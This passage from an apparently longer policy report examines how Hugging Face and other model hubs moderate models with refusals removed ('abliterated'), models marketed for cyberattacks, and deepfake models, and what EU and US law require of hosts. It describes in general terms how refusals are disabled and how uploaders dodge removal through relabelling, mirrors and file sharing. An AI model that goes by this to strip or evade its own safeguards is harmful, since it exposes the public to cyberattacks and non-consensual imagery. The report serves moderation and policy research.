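Finally, the hub can remove the model, often after a complaint. Under the procedure in Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a model gives a reason, and the report opens a public discussion. A public discussion suits a complaint about a broken file, but it is a poor way to handle one from a woman who has found a model trained on photographs of her face.

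### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face rewrote its community policy in 2023 and made consent a central principle. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) applies that principle both to what users see and to how the site's content represents people. The version in force in autumn 2026 dates from April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* summarises its bans on sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and the disclosure of private information. The policy also bans content designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

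ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces a clause that requires uploaders, before they publish, to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' index describes this as a duty on Australian users. An individual can comply by filtering a data set and testing the model, but the clause does not specify how much of either is enough.

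Hugging Face can disable a model or suspend an account for breaking its rules, and it can moderate content outside the listed categories as new risks appear. Users who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body.

### How Hugging Face applied the policy in 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having no safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is about one in 450 of the models on the site. One common tag, "abliterated", means that someone has found and disabled the part of the model's internal workings that triggers refusals. The count relies on uploaders' tags, so it misses altered models without one, and it probably includes multiple compressed copies of some models.

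In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyberattacks. A month later, the same person still had another altered version of GLM-5.3 on the site, behind a page of conditions. In the uploader's own tests, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts promoted models for hacking, and one said its model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

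The policy's wording may explain the difference, because it bans content designed for attacks, and a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any particular purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". Refusals can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July attack on its systems.

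However, if a hub judges a model's design mainly by the uploader's description, the uploader can delete the word "offensive" and keep the same weights. GitHub has a similar problem with tools for making fake sexual images. Under GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, staff consider a project's context, including how its maker has configured and marketed it. Configuration is harder to disguise than marketing. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to checking configuration would be testing how much less often it refuses requests than its parent model does.

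Hugging Face has clearer rules on sexual deepfakes, but its record on them is also patchy. In July 2025, the AI news site Transformer sent the company links to every model mentioned in an article on deepfake pornography of celebrities. The company removed some of the models but did not ban the prolific uploaders, according to an update to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In June 2026, most of those uploaders still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their content was gone, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. The site still hosted many similar tools.

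The non-profit AI Forensics then tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven produced fake nude images without any attempt to get around their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The summary of Moon's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) extends the finding to a majority of the hub's models, which a sample of nine cannot support. The test shows that someone looking for such a tool would have found one easily.

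### Why models are hard to moderate

Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, who study the regulation of online platforms, argue that model marketplaces are unusually difficult to moderate because a model can be both content and a tool. A moderator can decide whether a photograph is illegal by looking at it. A model may contain illegal material, such as memorised training images, but it can also produce an unlimited range of new material, most of which depends on what users ask for. The moderator therefore has to predict how people will use the model as well as inspect the file.

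Gorwa and Veale studied incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and found four main industry responses: attaching licences to models, restricting access or use, moderating automatically, and developing policies in public. Each helps in a limited way. For example, a licence can influence only people who read it, and automatic filters work best on things a computer can recognise, such as known malware or a banned word in a title.

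GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful forum posts, is an early example of a hub changing its response as it learned more. In June 2022 Hugging Face first left the model up with warnings and restrictions, then blocked all downloads, but other people already had copies by then.

### Deepfake models and Civitai's ban

In 2025, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models made to imitate identifiable people. The models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Most were on Civitai, and 96% imitated women. The subjects ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

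Hawkins and colleagues analysed the public records of models on Civitai and Hugging Face, such as names, descriptions and download counts. This let them cover thousands of models, but the method misses uploads with uninformative labels and cannot show what people made with the models they downloaded. Many uploaders signalled that they intended to make sexual images. Most of the models were small adapters, which a person could train in 15 minutes with about 20 photographs on a powerful home computer.

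Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, giving uploaders short notice before it removed the models. Its users organised an archive on Discord and copied models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them. If the Oxford count is a fair guide to what Civitai held, roughly one in seven of its models of real people reappeared there.

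Most of the models therefore did not move to the second-largest hub, at least not openly. This substantially reduced easy access, and the pressure came from private companies that answered to no regulator on the question. Payment companies have this power only over sites that depend on card payments. They also tend to care about the risk to their own business, so they could put the same pressure on lawful adult art or sex education.

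### How individual creators respond to hub rules

Hubs need uploaders to understand and accept their rules. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people who fine-tune image models in their own time. Seventeen had other full-time jobs, and two were freelancers who built models for clients. Participants reviewed rules based on Civitai's safety guidance, and those interviewed later also compared ways a hub could regulate uploaders.

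All 19 participants recognised the harm from models that make sexual images of children or realistic pictures of identifiable people. Twelve wanted hubs to ban such models firmly. Seven had reservations about strict rules, mainly because they couldn't be sure their own models were safe. They had not seen the training data of their base models and could not see what users did after release. Some said they had no control over their models once released. One participant ran test prompts on several base models and chose the safest, but no hub had told him how to do this or what result would be good enough.

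Kang and colleagues found that creators mostly use documentation to protect and promote themselves. Their disclaimers covered credit, intended uses and the source of the model, but included little about how they had trained it. When shown a tool for disclosing a model's origins, the creators saw it as a way to limit their liability for users' behaviour or to advertise their work. A hub that makes documentation compulsory should therefore expect a lot of disclaimers unless it asks for specific facts, such as the number of images of real people in the training data.

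Seventeen of the participants relied heavily on other creators for advice, most of them through Discord groups. The groups' own rules mainly protected members from each other. Members who copied another member's model without credit could lose their membership. The groups did not strictly enforce bans on harmful models unless the models harmed a member. Six participants shared their models only in private channels, where no hub policy applies.

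Creator groups are a promising place to teach people how to test a model, but they are a weak substitute for moderation. Kang and colleagues recommend that hubs replace vague instructions with concrete examples and checklists, and involve creators in writing the rules. One participant warned that people take new rules very personally, and the researchers infer that abrupt changes may drive creators to other sites.

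The sample is small and does not represent uploaders in general. Everyone in it lived in the United States and made image models, and language-model developers may care less about originality and style. Some participants joined through friends who had already taken part. In pilot interviews, people tended to give socially acceptable answers about responsible development, so the researchers changed how they introduced the subject. People who make models for harassment are unlikely to volunteer for an hour-long interview about ethics, so the sample probably includes no uploaders like the one in release C.

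### What the law requires of hosts in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, governs companies that store other people's content. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or block access to keep that protection. A host that loses the protection is liable only if a court finds that it broke some other law.

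The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. If a report would let a careful host see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the host counts as knowing about it from then on. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store, so the EU could not use it to make Hugging Face test every upload.

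These rules work for clearly illegal models, such as one built to generate child abuse images in a country that bans such tools. They help much less with release C. The Act defines illegal content by reference to other EU or national laws, and no offence clearly covers a language model without refusals. A report about release C would probably not oblige the hub to act.

Hugging Face can still remove release C under its own policy, but the Act requires hosts to apply their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. A host must give the uploader reasons for a removal, and all but small platforms must offer a free internal complaint procedure and cooperate with outside dispute bodies. A student whose model is removed therefore has the same right to an explanation as a company. Under this standard, the uploader of the model removed in October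 could reasonably ask why similar models stayed up.

The heaviest duties, including yearly assessments of risks to society, apply only to platforms the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), so it is probably well below the threshold. The comparison is rough because the Act also counts visitors without an account. User numbers are also an odd measure for a model hub, since one developer can download a model and make it available to millions of people.

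### What the law requires of hosts in the United States

American law gives hubs much more freedom. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. A fraud victim who sued Hugging Face for hosting release C would face this defence. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith, so a hub can take the model down with little legal risk.

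The protection has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property. A separate procedure for copyright keeps a host protected if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. Hugging Face's policy gives a claimant 14 business days to go to court after the uploader contests the notice.

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty covers the images but not the model that produced them. If a deepfake model's page includes sample pictures, the victim may be able to have those removed while the weights stay up.

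Courts have not settled whether model weights count as "information" under Section 230. They would probably accept the defence for a file that a stranger uploaded, but it is weaker if the hub also runs the model on its own servers and returns the answers, because the hub then helps create them. A hub could reduce its legal risk by offering altered models only as downloads and not running them for visitors.

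Neither EU nor US law requires a hub to remove a dangerous but lawful model, though both allow it to. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by requiring hubs to act on reports of a few listed types of dangerous model, such as leading models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. This duty would not violate the EU's ban on general monitoring, but in the United States it would need an exception to Section 230 and would probably face a free speech challenge.

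### Copies, foreign hosts and file sharing

Removing a model from one website does not remove it from others. One of the five malicious models that Hugging Face disabled in November was still available from Ollama, another host, when Faisal wrote about it. Chinese developers also use ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, and American and European regulators have little influence over what it hosts.

Strict rules can also make a host leave a country. Civitai withdrew from the United Kingdom after the Online Safety Act, the British law on harmful online content. British users lost access to the site's lawful models as well as its harmful ones, though anyone who used software to disguise their location could still reach it.

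People can also share models without a hosting service. *LibreAGI* (2026), a Korean forum post, describes a small members-only archive that distributes open models, most of them modified to remove refusals, over the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

These alternatives are less convenient, especially for large models. A 100-megabyte adapter can be sent in a chat message. Release C takes up 500 gigabytes, so at five cents a gigabyte, a typical cloud price, 1,000 downloads would cost the uploader $25,000. Hugging Face normally absorbs this cost. File sharing spreads it among the downloaders, but only if enough of them keep their computers running. A hub's refusal to host a model is therefore most effective against the largest models, which are also the most capable, and least effective against deepfake adapters.

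### Wrong removals and the power of one company

A hub that removes more material will also remove more useful research. In March 2021, GitHub deleted a security researcher's demonstration of a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange e-mail software, which criminals were already exploiting. Many researchers objected that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had treated a flaw in a Microsoft product differently from flaws in other companies' products. GitHub rewrote its rules within months. Under its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, it now allows material with both good and bad uses, assumes that people who post it mean well, and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

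Models without refusals also have research uses. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how to remove refusals this way, published the method in 2024 as part of a study of how models decide to refuse. He later told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about such models. A hub could remove the open copies and give researchers access through a real approval process. Somebody would have to review the applications, though, and a hobbyist without a university address might struggle to get approval.

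Mistakes also matter more because one site, Hugging Face, dominates. A developer can publish a removed model elsewhere, but most potential users will never see it. The company has sometimes treated similar models differently on political subjects. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that it took down several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice but left comparable ones of Joe Biden online. In one case a co-founder removed the model personally. The Xi models may well have broken the rules on impersonation, but the Biden models would have broken them too.

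Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, who has since stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks the promises. One promise is that anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, which, taken literally, would rule out removing any model.

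Nvidia earns money when people run open models, so it has reason to keep the Hugging Face hub large and little reason to remove a popular model for being dangerous. It also needs the US government's permission to sell chips abroad, which could make the hub more responsive to official requests. Outsiders could better judge these influences if Hugging Face published how many complaints it receives under each rule, how long it takes to decide, and how many removals it reverses on appeal.

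### The controls applied to releases A and C

The student in release A has little to fear from stricter hub rules, and the uploader in release C could evade some of them.

| Control | Release A | Release C |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | No burden, since the student uses a real name | Would probably send the uploader to another host |
| Test against the parent model | Could catch an accidental fall in refusals before release | Would detect the missing refusals |
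| Compulsory documentation | A few minutes' work | The uploader can lie, but the hub can identify the parent from the weights |
| Gated download | Unnecessary, and would put off some users | Slows casual users and records account names |
| Lower ranking | Unnecessary | Hides the model from people who are only browsing |
| Removal | A mistake is possible, with a right to complain in the EU | Stops new downloads from that page |

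The test against the parent model is the most useful of these because it helps the student as well as the public. If a hub automatically reported an accidental fall in refusals, the student would not need to design a test and could repair the model before anyone downloaded it.

For release C, timing matters most, because altered versions can appear within days of a model's release and interest in a typical model fades within weeks. A hub that waits for complaints and takes a month to decide will have served most of the downloads by then. It could instead hold altered versions of a short list of leading models for 48 hours, test them, and publish those that refuse about as often as the original models. People who only compress a model would lose two days. The uploader in release C would have to ask for a review, find another host or pay for the bandwidth.
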